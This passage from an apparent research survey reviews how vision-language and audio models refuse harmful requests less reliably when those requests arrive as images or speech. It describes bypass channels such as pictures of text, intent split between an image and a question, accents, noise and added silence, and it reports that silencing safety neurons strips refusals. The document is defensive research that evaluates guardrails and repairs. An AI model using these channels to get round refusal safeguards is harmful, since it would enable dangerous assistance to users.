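A language model can replace the fixed set of decoders. Broomfield and colleagues start from the idea that a model that responds safely to a request in one form should respond safely to every other form with the same meaning. The models they tested often failed to do so. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, gave harmful answers to 3% of a set of requests when they were written as plain text and 72% when they were shown as pictures of text. Models of that generation generally refused harmful requests most reliably in plain English, so the researchers proposed converting every input to it.

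Their defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, has the model first rewrite the whole input, including any images, as a plain English instruction that captures its core intent. The model then answers this instruction. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the model discards that answer and responds to the original input, so harmless users lose no detail to the rewriting.

Because of the last step, the model can still refuse the original input, so rewriting can add refusals but should not remove any. This matters for models such as Grok, which refuse less reliably in English than in some other languages.

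Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o and compared it with NeMo Guardrails, a widely used safety system from Nvidia.

| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with structure rewriting | 6% | 17% |
| Structure-rewriting check alone | 14% | 6% |

The two defences stopped about the same share of harmful requests, but NeMo wrongly refused far more harmless ones. The rewriting system does better than its own check because GPT-4o refuses some of the harmful requests that the check misses, as the last row shows. The check lets through 14% of harmful requests, and GPT-4o alone answers 44%. If their mistakes are independent, the combined system should answer 0.14 × 0.44, or about 6%, which matches the result. The number of added refusals of harmless requests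 is probably overstated, because most of the check's apparent errors were mistakes by the automatic judge.

The test used only the two multi-image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, along with 90 harmless instructions in the same formats. It did not include base64, low-resource languages, or attacks designed specifically against the rewriting step. An attacker who knew about that step might look for requests that sound harmless once the model has summarized them. The low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that rewriting works against those two attacks, but only suggestive evidence that it works for other channels.

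Rewriting also takes more compute. For each harmless request, the model has to write a plain version, answer it, and then answer the original, and a separate judge has to decide whether the first answer is a refusal. Broomfield and colleagues note that developers with access to the model's activations could check those for a refusal instead. This would combine conversion with a shared-representation defence, because the safeguard would use activations for plain English, where the refusal signal is usually strongest. It might also make the first answer unnecessary.

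Broomfield and colleagues recommend a converter at least as capable as the model it protects, because it has to understand the input at least as well. In their tests, models properly understood 45% of Welsh and Tamil instructions given as text, but only 3% of such instructions inside images. A converter that cannot read an image of Tamil text cannot rewrite it as plain text, which is dangerous only if the main model can read the image.

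### What captions, transcripts and translations leave out

Images can be converted to text by captioning them. Gou and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that does this, called ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"). The multimodal model first answers the user normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image with the user's question in mind and answers again from the description, without the image. The second attempt can draw on the refusal behaviour that the model learned from text. Most harmless requests skip the captioning step and keep their visual detail, but the method depends on the model detecting that its first answer was harmful.

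A caption is useful for safety only if it includes the detail that makes the request dangerous. In Xiao and colleagues' example of a question about "this mechanical item", a text safeguard can detect the danger if the caption mentions the firearm, but not if it mentions only metal parts on a table. Longer captions reduce this risk but take more time, and no caption can include everything in a photograph.

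Developers can handle speech the same way, by transcribing it and giving the transcript to a text guard. This should work when the words themselves are harmful. But someone can say "I could kill him" as a joke or as a threat, and both produce the same transcript. A transcript also omits the speaker's voice, which matters when a user asks the model to identify or imitate that person. It omits background sounds too, unless the system describes them separately.

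Translation preserves more of a request's meaning, but even a correct English version doesn't supply the local knowledge a guard needs for prompts like the Filipino one about the Badjao. Poor translation may partly explain why Zulu scored lowest of DecipherGuard's three forms, even after translation and fine-tuning.

Converting each channel separately can also miss a harmful request that is split between an image and a question. The question about the mechanical item is harmless alone, as is a photograph of a firearm in most contexts, so a system that checks the caption and the question one at a time can approve both. Structure rewriting avoids this by turning the whole input into a single instruction, provided the rewriting model identifies how the parts relate.

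Meaning can also be split between the user's message and the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which the model replaced the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words that only the prompt explained. A filter can decode a base64 answer without the prompt, but it cannot interpret those substitutes without it. Converting the input to plain text does not help if the safety check then covers only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their separate input check with a classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together.

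## Refusal when the harm is in an image

A picture can contain a harmful request as written words, show a harmful scene, or make a harmless-sounding question dangerous. Models refuse all three less reliably than harmful typed requests, though the gap varies widely. Researchers have studied the models' internals to find the cause, and two groups have used what they found to fix the problem.

### Written words and harmful scenes

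*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that varies the picture and the question separately. The test used 472 harmful requests and ten open vision-language models (VLMs, which take text and images) with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each request came with eight image conditions: no picture, a blank one, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself as plain type, handwriting or poster lettering. Each image condition came with three questions: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the picture, for a total of 472 × 8 × 3 = 11,328 inputs per model.

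When the question is neutral, all the harmful content is in the picture. The table compares refusal rates for this case with refusal rates for the typed request alone.

| Model | Typed request, no picture | Picture of the written request | Picture of a harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
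| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on words, including words that the model reads in a picture. That is plausible, but the user's intent is also less clear from a scene, which may have a harmless interpretation, than from a written request that states the harmful goal. The researchers also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which widens the gap in refusals between text and scenes.

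When the typed question was itself harmful, the image made little difference. Five models refused more than 90% of these requests in every image condition. Adding a harmful scene lowered the refusal rate most in Qwen2.5-VL, from 90.7% to 76.9%.

Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when given a harmful scene with an unrelated, harmless question. Answering a harmless question is usually the right response, though Li and colleagues see the low refusal rates as a sign that harmful images rarely trigger refusal. Some refusals also had little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL refused 18.6% of harmless questions when they came with a harmful scene and 18.4% with a harmless photograph.

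Writing a harmful request in a picture still makes it somewhat more likely to succeed than typing it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this on three models with MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in 13 categories. Each request comes in four versions: text only, text with a generated picture, text with the key phrase as an image, and text with both. They moved the whole instruction into the picture and compared the results with each version. The attack success rate rose in 126 of the 156 comparisons (3 models × 4 versions × 13 categories), and the average increase across all 156 was 6.99 percentage points. Compared with text only, the average increase was 11.60 points.

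The increase over text only averaged about 20 points in the four categories that cover legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions, and about 8 points in the other nine. For illegal activity, Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 0% to 1.0% and InternVL3-38B stayed at 0%. Much of the average increase therefore comes from requests for advice, where a harmful answer is usually less serious than one that helps with a crime.

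Poor reading probably doesn't explain why models refuse less often when a harmful request is in an image. Lee and colleagues asked three smaller models to transcribe pictures of text, and the transcripts scored between 98.4 and 100.0 out of 100 for matching the originals. The passages were harmless, so the test doesn't rule out a problem specific to harmful text. But if a model can read the words and still refuses less often, the cause is probably how it processes them afterwards.

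### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for that cause in individual neurons. In their study, a neuron is a single number that one component of one layer produces at the last token of the input, and each model has about a million of them. The researchers wanted to know whether the neurons that drive refusal of harmful text also drive refusal of harmful images.

They first ran each model on harmful and harmless inputs and labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They kept only the harmful inputs that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. A probe trained on content alone might pick out neurons that detect weapons, say, rather than neurons that cause refusal. This filtering reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the two groups still differ in content as well as in the model's response.

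The researchers then scored each neuron by dividing the difference in its average activation between the two groups by the standard deviation. A neuron that averages 3 on refused inputs and 1 on answered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores (3 − 1) / 0.5 = 4. They gave this score the sign of the neuron's weight in a probe and kept neurons that stood out strongly within their layer. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the researchers ran a causal test on the 500 strongest.

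In the causal test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. They measured how far this lowered the probability that the answer would begin with a refusal. Changing almost any neuron has some effect, so they did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool and computed

Z = (candidate's effect − average control effect) / standard deviation of control effects.

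Suppose the controls lower the refusal probability by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate that lowers it by 1.1 points then has a Z of 5. The researchers accepted a neuron only if its effect remained significant after they corrected for the number of neurons tested.

Some safety neurons can be hard to detect because others take over when one stops working. Li and colleagues therefore silenced the neurons they had confirmed, fixing each at its average value on harmless inputs, and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. Across the ten models, they found only 38% to 78% of the final set in the first round.

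For images, the same search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, all paired with the same neutral question. It covered one more component per layer than the text search.

### Text neurons and visual neurons

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, but only 0 to 9 visual ones. Li and colleagues silenced each set and measured the change in refusal rate on direct harmful requests, averaged over the eight image conditions, and on harmful scenes paired with the neutral question. The table shows the changes for five of the models, in percentage points.

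| Model | Neurons found (text, visual) | Direct requests: text set silenced | Direct requests: visual set silenced | Harmful scenes: text set silenced | Harmful scenes: visual set silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48, 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105, 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77, 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123, 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
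| Qwen3.5-9B | 100, 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |

Across all the models, silencing the text set lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by an average of 43 points, while silencing the visual set changed it by about 1 point. General ability barely changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results.

Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusal of harmful scenes in images by an average of 20 points, from 65% to 46%. This removed about 30% of the refusals, compared with about 47% for direct requests. At least part of the refusal mechanism is therefore shared between text and images, which is encouraging for a safeguard that acts on shared representations. The remaining refusals must depend on something the text search did not find.

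The visual neurons seem to respond to particular kinds of pictures rather than to harm in general. Silencing them lowered refusal by a median of 17 points on held-out pictures from the collection used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL, silencing a single neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on those pictures but had no effect on pictures from other sources. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so the neurons may be responding to features of that dataset.

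Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search, yet no neuron passed the causal test, so a count of zero doesn't mean that a model lacks visual safety. The search tests neurons one at a time and can miss a signal that many neurons carry together. GLM-4.1V's count of zero is less informative because the model refused only 5.7% of the pictures, leaving little refusal behaviour to trace.

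In some models, the text neurons control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Li and colleagues checked this on typed requests by comparing the drop in stock refusal phrases with the drop in responses that GPT-4o classified as refusals. For Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell only 0.09 times as much as stock phrases, so the model mostly kept refusing in other words. For Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals fell 1.12 times as much, so the neurons affected the decision itself.

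### How many directions visual safety needs

A signal that is spread over many neurons can still lie along a few directions in activation space. Li and colleagues therefore found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs and removed the first k of them from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · vₖ)vₖ.

If text safety depends on a few directions, removing those should have most of the effect, and removing more should add little. The researchers also removed random directions as a control. The table shows the percentage-point change in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate.

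| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Images | Random, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on text levelled off at about five directions, while the effect on images kept growing up to 50. Three other models showed the same growth for images. Li and colleagues conclude that text safety takes up about five directions and visual safety at least 50.

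The random-direction control makes this conclusion doubtful for Qwen2.5-VL. Removing one direction lowered refusal of images by 25 points beyond the effect of random directions, and removing 50 lowered it by 28, so nearly all of the effect beyond random came from the first direction. The text result is also hard to interpret. Removing five directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, so most of the text refusal mechanism must have survived. The other models have no random control, and the growth in their effects as more directions are removed might shrink in the same way with one.

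Images may also need more directions than text for every purpose, including safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two explanations. They examined only the language model's layers, not the image encoder or the connector. Their neuron results are stronger evidence of a difference between text and images than their count of directions is.

### Harmless questions about dangerous pictures

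Harmless wording is the hardest case for a safeguard that relies on words. A picture can make a harmless-sounding question dangerous, and Xiao and colleagues call the resulting loss of safety cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was explicit in the text, but to only 53.3% when the harm was in the picture.

To see what changes inside the model, the researchers took 300 pictures from MM-SafetyBench and paired each with two questions with the same intent. One question named the harmful activity, and the other sounded harmless because it referred only to the activity in the picture. They projected the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B onto two axes, one tracking refusal and the other tracking other aspects of the input's meaning. The two versions were close together on the meaning axis but far apart on the refusal axis,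 where the harmless-sounding version was nearer to compliance.

This suggests that the explicit words trigger refusal without much changing how the model represents the request. But a single axis captures only a small part of an input's meaning. Two requests could match on it and still differ in whether the model has inferred what the user wants to do.

Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers where refusal forms. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention to the image. They conclude that the model attends too little to visual danger. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because an image usually contains many more tokens than a short question. Each part of the image would therefore receive a smaller share even if the model treated text and images alike.

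### Recognizing the intent

In *MMAligner*, Zhang and colleagues tested models on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a text version and an image version. Refusal fell from 82.0% with text to 49.8% with images in Qwen2.5-VL, from 76.2% to 49.3% in Llama 3.2 Vision and from 41.6% to 0.6% in LLaVA-1.5. If the models refused less because they failed to understand the harmful pictures, their answers should often fail to address the request.

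Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5.4-mini to compare the non-refusals with the original text requests. Across four open models, 61% of these answers fully addressed the harmful request, 31% partly addressed it, and 7% were off-topic. The researchers combined the first two groups and reported that the models recognized the intent in 92% of cases.

That figure is probably too high, because an answer can be on topic even if the model didn't understand the purpose of the request. For LLaVA-NeXT, 69% of the answers were only partly relevant. The 61% that fully addressed the request are better evidence of understanding, since a model can hardly supply the harmful content without understanding what the user wants.

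Zhang and colleagues also used two models to judge whether the text and image versions had the same intent, and each classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as matching. But the judges received only the text part of the image version, so they could not check whether the picture conveyed the harm. The result therefore provides little evidence about what the tested models could see.

### Repairing the gap by steering

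Xiao and colleagues repair the gap with a method called safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They start from the difference

v = average of h over refused harmful text − average of h over risky image inputs that the model answered.

This vector moves a risky image input toward the region where the model refuses harmful text. It could also make the model refuse harmless pictures, so the researchers chose the layer and token position that gave the largest value of

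(increase in refusal score on risky inputs) − (increase in refusal score on harmless inputs).

If the vector from one layer raises the scores by 6 on risky inputs and 5 on harmless ones, its advantage is 1. If the vector from another layer raises them by 4 and 1, its advantage is 3, so the method picks that one despite its weaker effect on risky inputs. The best layers, 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 15 in Gemma 3 12B, came just before those in which refusal forms. Without changing the model, Xiao and colleagues then trained the vector to keep its effect on risky inputs and minimize its effect on harmless ones.

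The table shows the share of unsafe answers before and after.

| Test | Source of the risk | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | Dangerous picture | 34.1% → 1.5% | 69.4% → 3.0% |
| FigStep | Instructions written in the picture | 28.6% → 8.2% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
| SIUO | Safe picture and safe question, dangerous together | 46.7% → 19.8% | 68.9% → 23.4% |
| HoliSafe, one subset | Dangerous picture | 92.5% → 64.5% | 96.7% → 64.6% |

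The HoliSafe figures look much worse partly because the researchers scored that test by searching for refusal phrases, so a safe answer that gives a warning without using one of those phrases counts as unsafe.

Xiao and colleagues built the vector from 300 VLSBench examples, which could inflate its score on that test. But a vector built from SIUO examples did nearly as well on VLSBench, leaving 3.2% of Qwen's answers and 2.7% of Gemma's unsafe. So the improvement doesn't depend on examples from the same test.

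SRT also did more than add refusals, since the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% in Qwen and from 33.7% to 61.0% in Gemma. Scores on three tests of ordinary image questions hardly changed. One of them, MM-Vet, is not independent, because the researchers used all 217 of its questions as harmless training examples. None of the three focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

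### Repairing the gap by training

MMAligner changes the model itself, so it needs no extra computation when the model runs. Zhang and colleagues set a separate refusal threshold for images because of the modality offset. They pushed 20 harmless image inputs along the refusal direction derived from text, found the smallest push that made the model refuse each one, and used the median as the threshold.

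Training then moves harmful image inputs past this threshold. Let δ be an input's distance beyond the threshold, so that δ is negative if the input falls short. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues chose, the loss is

0.5 × log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)².

The first term is large when a harmful input falls short of the threshold, and the second grows when the input goes too far past it. The loss is 1.52 at δ = −3, 0.21 at δ = 1 and 1.25 at δ = 5, so training moves harmful inputs just past the threshold. The second term matters because extreme activations can damage the model's answers. A separate loss keeps the activations for harmless image inputs close to their original values.

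With 200 training pairs from MM-SafetyBench, MMAligner raised the average refusal rate on the remaining harmful requests from 38.1% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data reached 67.3%. MMAligner also raised the rate from 36.2% to almost 100% on VLGuard's test set, which it had not trained on. On SaLAD, a collection of everyday situations, the rate rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. Every model's rate on SaLAD is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a very small sample.

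These refusal rates are based on a generous definition that counts an answer as a refusal even if it only describes the picture or gives generic information. In the published examples, the trained LLaVA-NeXT describes a picture and its written phrase without declining the request. That answer is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model recognized the danger. The rates before training also vary with the scoring. LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.6% of the 972 image requests in one part of the paper and 25.4% of the 772 test requests in another, and the same answers, scored the same way, could not have produced both figures.

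The repair reduced the models' usefulness only slightly. Scores on two general image tests fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and none of the four models refused more than 3.3% of harmless image inputs. The repair was also fairly durable. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples, the repaired models still refused 83% of harmful image requests, compared with 44% for models that had received standard safety fine-tuning.

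Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. When they altered the pictures to weaken the refusal signal, at most 5% of the requests to any model led to a coherent harmful answer. When they controlled the activations directly, which an ordinary user can't do, the figure reached 30% for Qwen2.5-VL. The automated search for altered pictures was short, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

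Both repairs reuse the refusals the model learned from text, but neither works from text alone. SRT used 300 risky image inputs and MMAligner used 200 training pairs, far fewer examples than VLGuard or SPA-VL contains. A shared safeguard may therefore reduce the need for image data without eliminating it. It also can't cover harms that exist only in the image because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the model has no learned refusal for them to reactivate.

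### Which step fails

Some unsafe answers occur because the model fails to understand the input, such as the 37% in Xiao and colleagues' sample that ignored the picture's risky content. These failures seem rarer in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the example pictures include a phrase naming the activity, which makes the intent much easier to recognize.

Models also have the ability to refuse. Silencing text neurons reduces refusal of harmful scenes, and adding a vector from text can restore refusal when it is missing. The main failure therefore occurs after the model understands the picture, because the signal that reaches the refusal mechanism is too weak.

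It is less clear whether these models detect the harm but fail to refuse, or never fully detect it. Both repair studies measured activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track refusal, not harmfulness, so a low value fits either explanation. SRT provides some evidence that models detect at least part of the harm, because the same vector raised refusal more on risky image inputs than on harmless ones. But the risky and harmless inputs came from different test sets, so the model may have responded to other differences between them.

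Part of the problem may also arise before the language model's layers. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector, refusal rose to 70.8%, although the models lost more of their general ability than with MMAligner. Lee and colleagues found that image preparation alone can change how a model uses written evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-VL passages that contradicted what it had learned and scored its preference from −100 (it follows only typed passages) to 100 (it follows only pictures of them). Dividing the pictures the way LLaVA does moved the score from 9.7 to −37.2. If image preparation affects refusal in the same way, developers might need to recalibrate a safeguard after changing a model's image processing.

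## Refusal of spoken and audio requests

Many models answer harmful requests more often when the requests are spoken than when they are typed. Yet speech should be one of the easiest channels for text-trained refusal to cover, because a spoken request can contain the same words as a typed one. The size of the gap depends on how the model takes in sound, how its developers trained it and, to a surprising degree, how researchers measure the gap.

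### How speech enters a model

The oldest design transcribes speech and gives the transcript to a text model. If the transcript is accurate, the model refuses spoken requests as reliably as typed ones, but the transcript omits tone and background sound. Newer models process the sound directly.

In the first kind of model, an audio encoder and an adapter pass the recording to the language model, much as an encoder and a connector do for images. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) describes how developers typically train such models. They first train the encoder and adapter while keeping the language model fixed, so the sound has to fit a space that text has already shaped. They then train the language model too, which can weaken its existing refusals. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu et al., 2024) found that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.5%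 and 6.6% of typed requests, compared with 2.2% for the text model behind them on the same requests.

In the second design, a tokenizer turns the recording into symbols from a fixed set, which the language model processes much like text tokens. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models and suggests that this design preserves text safety better. The evidence is thin, because only three of the models were known to use audio tokens. Two of those, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave fewer harmful answers to audio than to text, but the paper attributes this to the models' poor understanding of audio.

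### What close alignment guarantees

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can differ between text and speech when a model represents them similarly. They compare the distributions of the model's middle-to-late activations for typed requests and their spoken versions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the divergence is at most δ, the probability of a harmful answer can differ between text and speech by at most √(δ/2).

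With δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. An attack that works 60% of the time as text would work at least 50% of the time as speech. Chen and colleagues call this the "alignment curse", and in their tests text attacks read aloud often did better than attacks designed for audio. Peng and colleagues found the reverse with a different set of attacks and models. The same limit also helps preserve refusals, since a model that answers 2% of harmful typed requests could answer at most 12% of the spoken ones.

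The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because a modality offset alone can make δ large. If a probe could tell speech activations from text activations 95% of the time, δ would be at least 1.62, which allows a difference of 90 points. The limit reaches 100 points at δ = 2. Chen and colleagues estimate that δ can fall below that value, but even δ = 1 allows a difference of 71 points. Similar activations therefore guarantee very little about the safety of speech, although perfect alignment would make it exactly as safe as text.

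### The gap between typed and spoken requests

Yang and colleagues gave five models 350 harmful questions, five times each. The instruction to give detailed steps was always typed, and only the question changed from text to speech. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Typed question | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 28.1% |
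| SALMONN-7B | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The SALMONN models are built on text models without safety training, so they had little refusal behavior to carry over. Gemini's low rates may be due to training on several modalities from the start, or to its separate safety filter.

Much of the gap in Qwen2-Audio seems to come from splitting the request between a harmless typed instruction and a harmful recording. When the model received only the recording, its rate fell from 28.1% to 10.1%, close to the 6.6% for the typed question without the instruction.

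Across the 12 models in *JALMBench*, the average attack success rate for plain harmful requests was 17.0% in text and 21.5% in audio. The average difference is modest, but some models had a much higher rate in audio, while others had a much lower one because they could barely process speech.

Results for newer models conflict. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 350-question test on Qwen2.5-Omni and found no extra risk from speech. The model gave harmful answers in 10.0% of attempts with a spoken question and 13.1% with a typed one. But *SARSteer* reports 42.0% for the same model on 250 of the same questions, also spoken and with the same typed instruction. The two studies used different synthetic voices and different automatic judges. In a human check, *SARSteer*'s judge labelled 43 of 314 safe answers as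 harmful, too few to explain the 32-point difference.

Only comparisons within a study are therefore reliable, and some of these still show a large gap. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate from 1.8% to 23.2%. *SARSteer* also shows progress between model generations, with Qwen2.5-Omni answering 42.0% of the harmful spoken questions and the newer Qwen3-Omni answering 7.2%.

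### Accents, noise and silence

The way a request is spoken can affect whether a model refuses it, even when the words stay the same. Peng and colleagues found that non-American accents tended to raise the attack success rate, probably because they were rarer in the training data. Simple changes to speed or background noise also made many models less safe. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly withstood single changes but often failed when changes were combined.

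*SARSteer* reports that editing speech had only a slight effect in 200 recordings from *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), a collection of edited speech. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to none of 50 accented requests, none of 50 with added emphasis, two of 50 with laughter and one of 50 unedited ones. The requests come from an old, widely used test set whose requests the model almost always refuses. Zero harmful answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

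Noise can also make a model look safer by making the request harder to understand. *SARSteer* reports that adding random noise to its main test cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6% to 27.2%, and attributes the drop partly to less intelligible speech.

Sound can change whether a model refuses a request even when the sound contains no words. Yang and colleagues (2024) typed harmful questions and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. The share of questions that Qwen-Audio answered at least once in five attempts differed from the text-only result by up to 32.6 percentage points. Plots of the activations suggest that the added sound moved the harmful questions to a new region. This may be a modality offset, but the plots include no harmless questions with added sound, so it is unclear whether those move the same way. A refusal threshold calibrated on typed requests could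 fail in the new region, even though the question is still typed.

### Safety directions taken from audio

The most direct way to steer an audio model is to compute a safety direction from recordings. *SARSteer* tested two such directions, and both usually made the models less safe. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack success rate rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one direction and to 90.8% with the other.

The first result is weak evidence against audio directions. The researchers subtracted the average activation for harmful recordings from the average for safe ones, then added the difference to the model's activations. This is the usual refusal direction with its sign reversed. Adding it makes a harmful request look more harmless, so we would expect more harmful answers if the direction worked.

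The second direction pointed from harmful requests the model had answered to harmful requests it had refused, so adding it should have increased refusal. But adding it also raised the attack success rate in Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, though it lowered the rate in Voxtral-Mini from 34.0% to 26.8%. The increases are better evidence of a problem, although the answered and refused requests may also have differed in topic.

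The researchers argue that harmful and safe recordings lie too far apart in every layer for a direction between them to be meaningful, whereas typed requests overlap in early layers and separate later. They support this with a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, which was 0.06 between harmful and safe recordings and 0.67 between the typed versions. But that measure subtracts each group's average first, so it can't show how far apart the groups are. Yang and colleagues' 2024 plots of Qwen2-Audio's last layer suggest almost the opposite, with a narrower boundary between harmful and harmless questions in speech than in text. It is therefore unclear whether audio activations are a poor source of safety directions in general or only in these experiments.

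### SARSteer

SARSteer takes its direction from typed words while keeping the recording in place. The researchers ran 100 harmful recordings through the model twice, once with the normal instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that" added to it. The direction is

v = average of h(recording, instruction + refusal) − average of h(recording, instruction).

Each recording appears in both averages, so any constant shift the sound causes cancels out. This may be why the method works without the re-centring that *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* needs to apply text-only directions to images and video.

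To limit over-refusal, the researchers found the ten directions along which the model's activations varied most across 100 safe recordings, and removed those directions from v. For example, in two dimensions, if v is (3, 4) and safe requests vary only along the first axis, the corrected vector is (0, 4). The model adds one-tenth of the corrected vector to its activations as it generates an answer.

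From their paired harmful and safe requests, the researchers computed a balanced refusal rate:

(1 + refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on safe requests) / 2.

The score is the average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of safe requests it doesn't refuse, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of harmful requests and 21.6% of safe ones, for a score of 70.2%. A defensive prompt raised refusals to 90.0% of harmful requests and 63.6% of safe ones, which lowered the score to 63.2%. SARSteer did better on most models.

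| Model | Attack success rate, before and after | Balanced refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% → 31.2% | 71.8% → 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% → 5.2% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% → 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.2% |

The benefit is much smaller on the three newer models at the bottom. For Qwen3-Omni, attacks succeeded on about five fewer of the 250 requests, and the balanced score fell slightly.

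An independent test by Yu and colleagues also gave mixed results. On typed text with audio, SARSteer reduced the attack success rate from 23.2% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 60.2% to 33.4% in MiniCPM-o, but had almost no effect in VITA-1.5 (22.0% to 21.8%). It also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate for harmless instructions with alarming wording from 41.3% to 59.3%, whereas *SARSteer* reports that the model refused only 0.8% of safe spoken requests. The correction uses safe recordings, so it may not prevent refusals of safe requests that arrive as text.

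### RRS

Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), the method in Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper, changes the model's weights. It uses 700 pairs of spoken questions, one harmful and one harmless, with nearly the same wording, such as how to teach a dog to kill cats and how to teach it to befriend them. The researchers add a typed note telling the model to refuse the harmful question. They then subtract the last-layer activation for the harmless question from the one for the harmful question with the note, and average the differences over all the pairs.

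Some of that difference reflects the topic, so RRS keeps only the parts that push the model toward a refusal. In Qwen models, refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The score for that word is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. If the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the differences are (0.5, 0.4, −0.2), their contributions are 1.0, −0.4 and −0.1, and RRS keeps only the first, which is the only positive one. For each model, the researchers kept the top 25% or 51% of contributions and set the rest to zero.

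Let s be the resulting vector. Training moves the activations for harmful questions toward their original values plus s. It moves those for harmless questions toward their original values minus s, which limits over-refusal. A penalty on large weight changes helps preserve the model's other abilities.

| Model | Harmful speech with typed instruction | Harmful text | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
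| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 19.5% → 0.5% | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 10.9% → 2.8% | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 13.1% → 2.7% | 1.7% → 2.2% |

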